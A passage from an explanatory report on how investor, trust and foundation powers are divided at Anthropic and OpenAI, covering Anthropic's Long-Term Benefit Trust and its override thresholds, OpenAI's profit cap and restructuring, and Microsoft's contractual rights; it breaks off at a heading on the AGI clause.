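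### Who gained from the missing votes

By the time of Anthropic's listing, shareholders' voting power was far out of proportion to their stakes. Each of the seven co-founders owned about 2 percent of the company, according to Dina, which gave them a combined stake about as large as Amazon's. Common stockholders elected two of the co-founders to the board, but Amazon could not elect any directors with its shares.

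Non-voting stock makes everyone else's votes count for more. If holders of 28 percent of a company's shares cannot vote, a 14 percent stake carries about 19 percent of the votes, assuming every other share has one vote. This benefited the founders as well as venture funds with voting preferred stock, which could choose their director without competing with Amazon or Google. The LTBT gained in a different way, since its right to elect directors did not depend on how much anyone invested.

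Amazon and Google could still protect themselves through contracts. Zinner points out that suppliers' agreements with Anthropic govern when it can draw financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments and what happens if it does not pay rent. These rights are not evidence that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that selling Claude through the cloud companies gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", so they have some sensitive information even without board seats.

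Withholding votes and board seats from Amazon and Google reduced their formal power over Anthropic, but it also meant that more of their influence came from contracts. A supplier acting under a contract does not owe Anthropic a director's duties, so it can enforce a payment term or decline to renew purely for its own commercial advantage.

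## Trusts and foundations above shareholders, and how investors can override them

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), rather than investors, has the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's whole board. Both bodies are meant to protect a public mission when it conflicts with profit. A large enough vote of Anthropic's shareholders could change or end the LTBT's powers without the trustees' consent, but OpenAI's investors have no such override.

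### How the LTBT came to choose most of the board

Anthropic created the LTBT in 2023, when it closed its Series C round. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the company amended its charter at that point to create Class T stock for the trustees to hold. The stock pays nothing. Its value lies in the right to elect directors, which grew in stages. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, traced the stages through Anthropic's charters:

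| Directors the LTBT could elect | When the right began |
| --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | At the start |
| 2 of 5 | May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised $5 billion |
| 3 of 5 | May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion |

Anthropic raised money so quickly that the LTBT gained its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November, two and a half years before the fallback date. The investors' money therefore caused them and the founders to lose their board majority sooner. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the LTBT.

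Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Fried and Reiter found that the trustees can apparently remove the directors they elect at any time and without giving a reason. None of the trustees sits on the board, so they have to act through directors, who may come to disagree with them after a few years inside the company.

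### What the trustees hear about, and who can take them to court

Anthropic has to tell the LTBT in advance about certain actions. loops found that the list in the September 2026 charter included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. AI Lab Watch found that an earlier version required five calendar days' notice of a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the votes.

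The trustees could use the five days' notice to fill an empty board seat or replace a director who was about to approve the deal, but the notice does not give them a veto. Changing the board would help only if the deal needed board approval and the trustees already had a candidate in mind. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent of the votes, though it did not know what drawbacks that would have for the company. A transfer of 49 percent would not have triggered this clause under the 50 percent threshold.

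A small set of parties can also take the trustees to court. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for misusing its assets. The trust agreement therefore names who can enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, these are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

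Some readers feared that this clause let shareholders take over the LTBT. Hutcheson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a milder reading, in which the enforcers can stop trustees from departing from the trust's purpose. Hutcheson could not tell whether they could also dissolve the trust. The milder reading fits how purpose trusts normally work. Under that reading, an enforcer would have to show that the trustees broke the rules, which an override does not require.

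Only the company the LTBT's trustees oversee and its larger shareholders can sue them, so a member of the public who thought the trustees had given safety too little weight could not. The trust's purposes include the stockholders' financial interests as well as the public benefit, so one of those shareholders could argue in court that the trustees had given money too little weight. The shareholder would probably lose, because the trustees have wide discretion over how to balance the two.

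### The override while Anthropic was private

Anthropic's charter set a shareholder threshold for changing the terms of the LTBT's stock. From November 2025, shareholders could reach it in either of two ways:

- **The 85 percent vote:** holders of at least 85 percent of all votes agree.
- **The group-by-group vote:** holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, 50 percent of the Series A preferred stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock all agree.

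Neither vote counted the LTBT's own shares or non-voting stock, which excluded Amazon and Google. The Series A holders had a separate vote even though later investors put in far more money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, led the Series A in 2021, so the separate vote may have given a veto to some of the investors closest to Anthropic's mission.

To see how the two votes differ, suppose a company's founders hold 20 percent of the voting power, Series A investors 10 percent, other preferred investors 40 percent and staff 30 percent.

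| Group | Share of all votes | Consent needed in the group-by-group vote | Votes this requires, as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Series A | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Other preferred | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Staff | 30% | None | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The group-by-group vote can pass with half of all votes, even if every employee objects, but holders of just over a quarter of the founders' shares can block it. The seven co-founders had roughly equal holdings. If the charter's definition of founders covered all seven, any two of them could have blocked this vote, because the other five would have held only 71 percent of the founders' shares.

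Any combination of holders can supply the 85 percent vote, but any bloc with more than 15 percent can block it. In the example, the founders, the staff and the other preferred investors could each do so as a group. The founders can therefore block both votes. If new funding reduced them to 10 percent, the remaining holders could reach 85 percent without them, but only if about 94 percent of those holders' votes were in favour.

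The founders' voting share was probably close to the 15 percent needed to block the 85 percent vote, and the published figures fall on both sides of that threshold. Dina's estimate that each founder held about 2 percent of the company gives them about 19 percent of the votes, excluding Amazon's and Google's shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 240 million shares each and describes a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5 percent of the company. Those numbers imply about 1.4 percent each and a combined voting share of about 14 percent. With that share, the founders would have needed a few allies to block the vote, and these would not have been hard to find among thousands of staff and investors.

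The override was easier before November 2025, when it took either 75 percent of all votes or a simple majority within each of the three groups. In the example, just over 35 percent of all votes could have been enough. Anthropic had described the required majorities as increasing while the LTBT's power phased in, but the LTBT gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024, a year before the thresholds rose. AI Lab Watch wrote that the company's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these thresholds.

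### The charter or the trust agreement

AI Lab Watch thought the thresholds were the override, or at least a large part of it. After reading the September 2026 charter, loops disagreed, because converting the LTBT's share into ordinary stock under that charter requires the LTBT's consent as well as the shareholders' supermajorities. Such a vote cannot override the trustees, so loops concluded that the real mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

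loops is very probably right. Delaware law gives each class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's rights, and the LTBT holds all of the Class T stock. Shareholders with 85 percent of the votes would still have needed the trustees to vote for their own removal. AI Lab Watch had noticed a further obstacle, a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic to disempower the holder of Class T stock for as long as that stock existed, and had set it aside as a puzzle.

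On this reading, the charter's thresholds protected the LTBT. Even if the company had persuaded or pressured them, the trustees could not have given up their power without wide support from shareholders. If the older charter's 75 percent board vote had applied to the seven-seat board, six directors would have had to approve the change, so any two could have stopped it.

Because the trustees hold their stock subject to the terms of the trust agreement, the agreement could do things the charter could not, such as require them to vote for a change that the shareholders wanted, or end the trust. This fits the lawyers' 2023 account, which describes a supermajority of stockholders amending the trust and its powers. The agreement may have used the charter's thresholds, but in May 2026 Fried and Reiter, who had studied the charters, still described the size of the supermajority as unspecified. The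 charter's 85 percent threshold therefore likely applies to the override too, but this is not confirmed.

### Staff votes after the listing

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it changed who could override the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust agreement had become public with the prospectus a few weeks earlier. Anthropic also announced a new Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. It carries no claim on profits and gives holders a vote "only on certain limited matters".

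One of those matters appears to be the LTBT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the LTBT if the employees join them. The founders would act through the majority vote of their Class F share. The trust agreement and the new charter set the exact majorities, and the most important is the share of Class E votes required from staff. A threshold of two-thirds rather than half would let slightly more than a third of the staff vote block the founders.

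On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors have lost their part in the override. The founders and staff do not need their consent, and investors cannot outvote the Class F share to remove the LTBT themselves. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) could still describe investors as having a veto, but by November the veto belonged to Anthropic's founders and staff.

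Whether employees would protect the LTBT is hard to predict. Many joined because of the company's mission, but they also own shares. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls staff paid in equity "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission. Anthropic's management has some influence over who votes because it decides whom to hire. Rijo found that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock. This keeps a rival's staff out of the vote, but it also takes the vote away from anyone who quits in protest and joins another AI company.

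Anthropic has planned for the LTBT's stock disappearing or passing to someone else. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only shareholders can enforce that duty.

The LTBT's power also has a side effect that suits management. Because the LTBT alone elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

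### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC after the October 2025 restructuring. The March 2026 round would have diluted that to about 22 percent if the Foundation bought no new shares. Its power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

The Foundation also has public officials watching it. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They let it proceed on conditions. The main ones in the statement from Delaware's attorney general were these:

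- The Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
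- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release goes further than the usual investor vetoes. Anthropic's trustees have no such power and would have to persuade their directors to stop a release, or replace them. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's charter gives directors no specific instruction on how to weigh safety against shareholders' interests.

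OpenAI's investors cannot vote to end any of these arrangements. Fried and Reiter call the Foundation's directors "fully insulated" for that reason, and Anthropic's trustees "partly insulated". An investor who wanted to weaken the Foundation would need its agreement and, in practice, the attorneys general's acceptance. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the 2025 terms if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors could then obtain changes by refusing to pay a high price for the shares.

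The Foundation may not often use its powers against the company. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried argues that Sam Altman selected the current board. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success, so a decision that costs the company money leaves the Foundation's directors with less to give to the causes they choose. The attorneys general might intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political strength to do so effectively.

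### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the LTBT came before its thresholds were public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had advertised an independent body while keeping secret how easily shareholders could strip its power. The LTBT has to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and the post notes that the trust's drafters could have left it weak unintentionally.

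Parts of that criticism are now weaker. AI Lab Watch found no major flaw in the charter, which it counted as a small point in Anthropic's favour. The thresholds that applied from late 2025 were high, and the trust agreement is now public.

The trustees' record is less reassuring. The LTBT was due to elect its first director in September 2023, and Anthropic announced the appointment in May 2024. In January 2026 only three trustees were serving. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. By October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concluded that the LTBT looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety. A strong right to elect directors does little for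 people worried about dangerous models if the trustees do not know which directors would act on the danger.

Anthropic defends the override as a failsafe, arguing that without it no one could correct trustees who misjudged the public interest or damaged the company for no benefit. The lawyers' 2023 account similarly describes it as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

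Fried and Reiter make the fullest case for such a failsafe. They think people appointed to guard a mission may not only do too little, as most critics fear, but also do too much, harming investors and setting back the mission. They call this second danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on matters affecting that mission. Disputes stayed private for two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states sold Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months afterwards. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything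 it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors apparently acted partly because of safety concerns, and they put the investors' money at risk. After Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left, and prominent safety researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

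Foundations control other large companies without such trouble. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the Danish drug maker's shareholder-elected directors, and the Hershey Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate company. Both need steady profits to fund their charitable work, so they want roughly what other investors want. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's mission could require it to give up a profitable model, and the LTBT's directors might face the same choice.

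The comparison is useful but based on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose mission guardians could be sharply at odds with investors, and one, Anthropic, has not yet been tested. Unilever had other problems in the months when it lost market value, so the loss can't be attributed to the licence decision alone. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had left Altman in place. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

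Fried expects the override to work mostly as a threat, with trustees pushing in their preferred direction but backing down before investors lose patience and remove them. That description fit Anthropic while it was private, although the founders could already block the group-by-group vote. Since the listing, the trustees have had more reason to worry about the founders and staff. This group may be more sympathetic to the mission than a venture fund, but it includes the executives whom the LTBT's directors are supposed to supervise.

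Competition may restrain both bodies more than any override does. If OpenAI or Anthropic gives up a profitable but risky project, Fried and Reiter expect a company without mission guardians to take it up, perhaps with engineers who left over the decision. They cite a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on a change in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had previously paused work on models it could classify as dangerous, but decided it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. There is no sign that shareholders had to threaten the LTBT to get this change.

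## OpenAI's profit cap and the money tied to ending it

From 2019 to October 2025, OpenAI limited both how much its investors could earn and how much say they had. Under its capped-profit rule, each investor's return stopped at a fixed multiple of the money invested, and any excess went to the nonprofit. Investors who promised OpenAI billions in 2024 and 2025 made much of that money conditional on a new structure, and OpenAI dropped the cap before the deadline. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it abandoned that part.

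### How the cap worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations. By 2019 its donors had given $137 million in cash, but it thought it would need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore created a partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors bought interests in the partnership, and staff also received them.

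When OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, it explained that it negotiated a cap with each investor in advance. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. The most an investor could receive was:

payout = min(share of profits, cap multiple × investment)

"Share of profits" here means an amount in dollars, and the investor gets the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose an investor put in $10 million with a cap of 100, and this bought 1 percent of the profits. The payout would stop at $1 billion:

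| Total profits paid out | 1 percent of that | Investor receives | Excess for the nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm took part in the first round, told Fortune (2026) that he had invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. That bought about 5 percent of the company, with returns capped at $5 billion. Without dilution from later rounds, the stake would have reached the cap once OpenAI had paid out $100 billion in total.

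The formula set a maximum return, but investors had no right to be paid anything. OpenAI warned them that it had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. Only directors without a stake in the partnership could vote on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

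### How the cap changed what investors wanted

Up to the cap, an investor with 1 percent of the profits gains a cent from every extra dollar OpenAI pays out, like any other 1 percent owner. Once the investor expects to reach the cap, it has nothing to gain from further growth and would rather be paid now than see the money reinvested.

The cap also affects how much risk an investor wants the company to take, but only when the investor's expected payout is close to the cap. Suppose OpenAI is on course to pay out $100 billion, but could instead take a gamble with an even chance of paying out $300 billion or nothing. An ordinary 1 percent shareholder would favor the gamble, because it would replace a certain $1 billion with an average of $1.5 billion. The investor with the $1 billion cap would oppose it, because their average payout would be only $500 million.

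If OpenAI is on course for only $10 billion and the gamble could triple that, both investors gain the same from taking it. Most of OpenAI's investors were in this position for most of the time the cap existed. OpenAI projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, so no investor was close to collecting a hundredfold return. During those years, the cap gave investors little reason to want a slower or more careful company.

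The profit cap also gave the nonprofit an unusual financial interest. The nonprofit would receive very little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, and after that it would receive nearly everything. Its directors had a duty to put the mission first, but under the cap the nonprofit stood to gain financially from growth that might conflict with caution.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling computing capacity to OpenAI than from its capped return.

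### Later caps and the order of payment

OpenAI did not publish the profit caps for later investors. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's. In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post that collected the public evidence.

An investor with a lower cap multiple could still reach the cap at a higher company value if they invested at a higher valuation. Ignoring dilution, an investor who enters at a $1 billion valuation with a cap of 100 times their investment reaches the cap when OpenAI is worth $100 billion to its owners. One who enters at $300 billion with a cap of five times reaches it at $1.5 trillion.

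The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and rises roughly sixfold in ten. An investment growing more slowly than 20 percent a year would never reach its cap. If the reports were right, OpenAI had weakened the caps well before it proposed to abolish them.

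The clearest account of who would be paid, and when, comes from Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, who drew on documents that Fortune had seen. They set out the position once Microsoft completed its investment of up to $10 billion that January:

| Stage | Microsoft | Other investors and staff | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first investors recover their capital | Waits | First investors are paid | Waits |
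| Microsoft recovers its $13 billion | 75% of profits | Split of the remaining 25% not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft earns a profit of $92 billion; the others earn about $150 billion | 49% | 49% | About 2% |
| Both groups have reached their caps | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Whichever of the two groups reached its cap first would give up its 49 percent to the nonprofit, while the other continued to collect its share.

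OpenAI would have had to make about $17 billion of profit for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion, and another $188 billion for Microsoft to reach its cap. Adding Microsoft's capital to the two caps gives about $255 billion. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the columnist Matt Levine put the total at about $272 billion.

In January 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion, returns large enough to reach the profit caps were a remote prospect. By March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, valued OpenAI at $260 billion before its own investment. Investors could now imagine reaching the caps, so they had more to gain from removing them.

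### The October 2024 round

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. It told the investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit business within two years, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

Reports differ on what would happen if it did not. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* cited a Wall Street Journal report that investors could withdraw their money. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that only some investors had the right to renegotiate or take back their funds. The contracts are not public, and different investors may have had different terms.

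Either penalty would have strained OpenAI's finances. The company expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, so returning $6.6 billion would have cost it more than that year's expected loss. If the investment had become debt instead, OpenAI would have owed the money whether or not it made a profit, and the investors' claims would have ranked ahead of every shareholder's.

But investors' right to take their money back was more useful as protection if OpenAI failed than as a threat if it did well. At SoftBank's $260 billion valuation, a stake bought for $6.6 billion was worth about $10.9 billion, so investors who reclaimed what they had paid would have given up a gain of about $4.3 billion. That gain may have depended on the restructuring, though, since SoftBank expected the profit cap to be removed.

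### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of it to co-investors. It divided the money into two tranches, parts of a promised investment that fall due at different times or on different conditions. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the amounts:

| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
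| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change to the order in which each group received profits and the limits on those profits. The published condition did not mention the nonprofit's control of the board.

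SoftBank's own part of the second payment was eventually $22.5 billion. It had promised $10 billion of this whether or not OpenAI restructured, so at most $12.5 billion of its own money depended on the restructuring, along with $7.5 billion from the co-investors. News reports often described the full $22.5 billion as dependent on it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could also have looked for other investors to replace any money withheld.

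Until OpenAI restructured, SoftBank held "convertible interest rights" instead of shares. Once OpenAI met the condition, these rights would convert into preferred stock with the usual priority in a sale, and that stock would automatically become common stock if the company went public. SoftBank negotiated these terms before the company that would issue the shares existed.

### From the December 2024 plan to the May 2025 retreat

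OpenAI published its first plan on 27 December 2024. The plan would turn the for-profit business into a PBC with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and use its wealth for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI (2024) argued that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

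The plan would remove the profit cap, letting investors keep more of the profits, and end the nonprofit's control, making the board less likely to sacrifice those profits for the mission. Investors did not necessarily need both changes. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer that ending the nonprofit's control would significantly improve OpenAI's value to investors.

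Opponents focused their efforts on the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Former OpenAI employees helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign's open letters. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour organisations and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Elon Musk sued as an early donor, not as an investor, and later lost before a jury, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

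On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In a letter to staff published with the announcement, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. He argued that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

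The retreat was consistent with the condition SoftBank had published five weeks earlier, which concerned only how profits were divided. The October 2024 investors may have had broader terms, but none is known to have asked for its money back.

### The October 2025 closing

OpenAI still had to satisfy the attorneys general on the details and get Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft gave in return for changes to their partnership. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Altman later said he had assured California's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

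On 25 October, Reuters (2025) relayed a report that SoftBank's board had approved the $22.5 billion, provided that OpenAI completed the restructuring. OpenAI did so three days later. Staff and other investors held 47 percent of the new company, according to The Daily Upside, alongside Microsoft's 27 percent and the nonprofit's 26 percent.

SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion on 26 December, raising its stake to about 11 percent. Co-investors contributed $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, as SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records, so the round reached $41 billion.

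### What investors gained and the nonprofit gave up

Investors exchanged interests with capped returns for shares with no cap, and they gained a clearer path to selling those shares on a stock exchange. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the new structure could give shareholders a more prominent voice.

That voice comes mainly from the duties of a PBC's directors. Under the 2019 documents, OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any investor's financial interest, whereas the PBC's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough to sue over how the directors balance these interests under Delaware's 2 percent rule. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose the board.

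The nonprofit exchanged a claim on very large profits for a share of all profits. Using Levine's total for the caps and the 2 percent share reported in 2023, its position would have been roughly as follows:

| Total eventually paid to owners | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $128 billion | $104 billion |
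| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The old arrangement becomes better for the nonprofit once total payments exceed about $370 billion. This calculation makes the old caps look more favorable to the nonprofit than they were, because it leaves out what OpenAI would have owed to later investors such as SoftBank, as well as the reported 20 percent annual increases. Including the later caps would raise the break-even point, possibly by a lot. The calculation also leaves out future dilution of the 26 percent.

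The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Lovely cites a report that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation. That would recover some of what the nonprofit gave up, but probably only a small part in the extreme scenarios for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Mowshowitz's charge of theft depends on those scenarios. If OpenAI earns moderate profits, the nonprofit did well from the exchange.

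### Did conditional money force the change?

OpenAI itself made the strongest statement that investors required it to restructure. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure "are conditioned on near-term structure changes".

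The conditions were real, but the letter is weak evidence that OpenAI accepted them reluctantly. The company was trying to persuade a regulator not to block the plan, so it had a strong incentive to present it as a financial necessity. OpenAI's management had also negotiated the deadlines it cited.

OpenAI had its own reasons to drop the cap, so its leaders had little reason to defend it against investors. Its staff also held capped interests, and the letter included a complaint that rivals were offering top researchers lucrative packages. Ordinary shares are easier to explain to a recruit than a capped claim in a partnership, and they are worth more if the company does extremely well.

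The timing also suggests that the plan predates the October 2024 contracts. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganisation for the past year, which would mean it began several months before that funding round. Investors may already have been asking for the change in private, but the contracts seem more likely to have committed OpenAI to a plan it was already developing than to have imposed one it had resisted.

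Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, went further and argued that the cap did not really constrain OpenAI's fundraising. Zingales thought the restructuring was meant to escape the requirement to use AI for humanity's benefit. OpenAI had indeed raised very large sums under the old structure, and SoftBank had committed $20 billion even if the cap stayed. But Zingales based the argument on the 100-times cap, which applied only to the first round, and both the October investors and SoftBank had invested on the understanding that OpenAI intended to restructure.

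Losing the conditional $20 billion would have seriously hurt OpenAI but might not have destroyed it. The company expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in through 2029, and $20 billion was about a sixth of that. The larger danger was that later investors would have refused to pay similar prices for capped interests. Management and investors agreed on ending the cap. The money probably determined when OpenAI did so and made it costly to change course.

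Investors had less influence over whether the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. OpenAI had proposed ending that control, and the attorneys general helped preserve it. OpenAI was still able to raise money with the nonprofit in control. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

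## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2024 without getting a vote on its board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights", according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed. Microsoft's contracts instead gave it a veto over a few corporate decisions, made it OpenAI's only cloud supplier and let it build products on OpenAI's models. Much of the detail became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, and Musk's side chose many of the exhibits to support his case.

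### The investments and what came with them

Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with discounted computing in 2016, in return for a credit as a sponsor. It started investing in 2019, once OpenAI had created its capped-profit partnership. A January 2026 court order, FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, sets out each investment:

| Date | Amount | Most Microsoft could receive | Rights that came with it |
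| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Further rights to the technology |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | Not stated | Not stated |

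The exclusive supply agreement stopped OpenAI from buying cloud computing elsewhere, so its growth depended on how fast Microsoft could add capacity. In January 2023 Sam Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that OpenAI was out of capacity. It had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up for ChatGPT.

But Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own AI teams, and called the result "a massive dependency". In April 2022 he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's operating system in its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more valuable company.

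The licences protected Microsoft against that outcome. They let Microsoft build its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI kept the right to sell products too. Microsoft could also place 20 employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Engineers who work alongside a developer's staff can learn far more about how the developer builds its models than an investor can from board papers.

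OpenAI also paid Microsoft a percentage of its revenue. When a company is losing money, a revenue share is worth more to an investor than the same share of profits, because the company owes the payments even if it makes no profit. Microsoft therefore earned money from OpenAI's sales, as well as from the cloud services OpenAI bought, before OpenAI had any profits to share.

### The veto over major decisions

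An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. The partnership agreement required approval from a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it alone could give or withhold that approval.

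The list resembles the protective provisions that venture investors usually negotiate. Like those provisions, the memo, as GeekWire describes it, gives Microsoft no say over who runs OpenAI, which models it trains or when it releases them. Piedmont Exedra describes the right more broadly, as one to participate in major decisions that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. If the later contracts went that far, Microsoft could perhaps have objected to some product decisions, but there is no public sign that it tried.

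### The AGI clause

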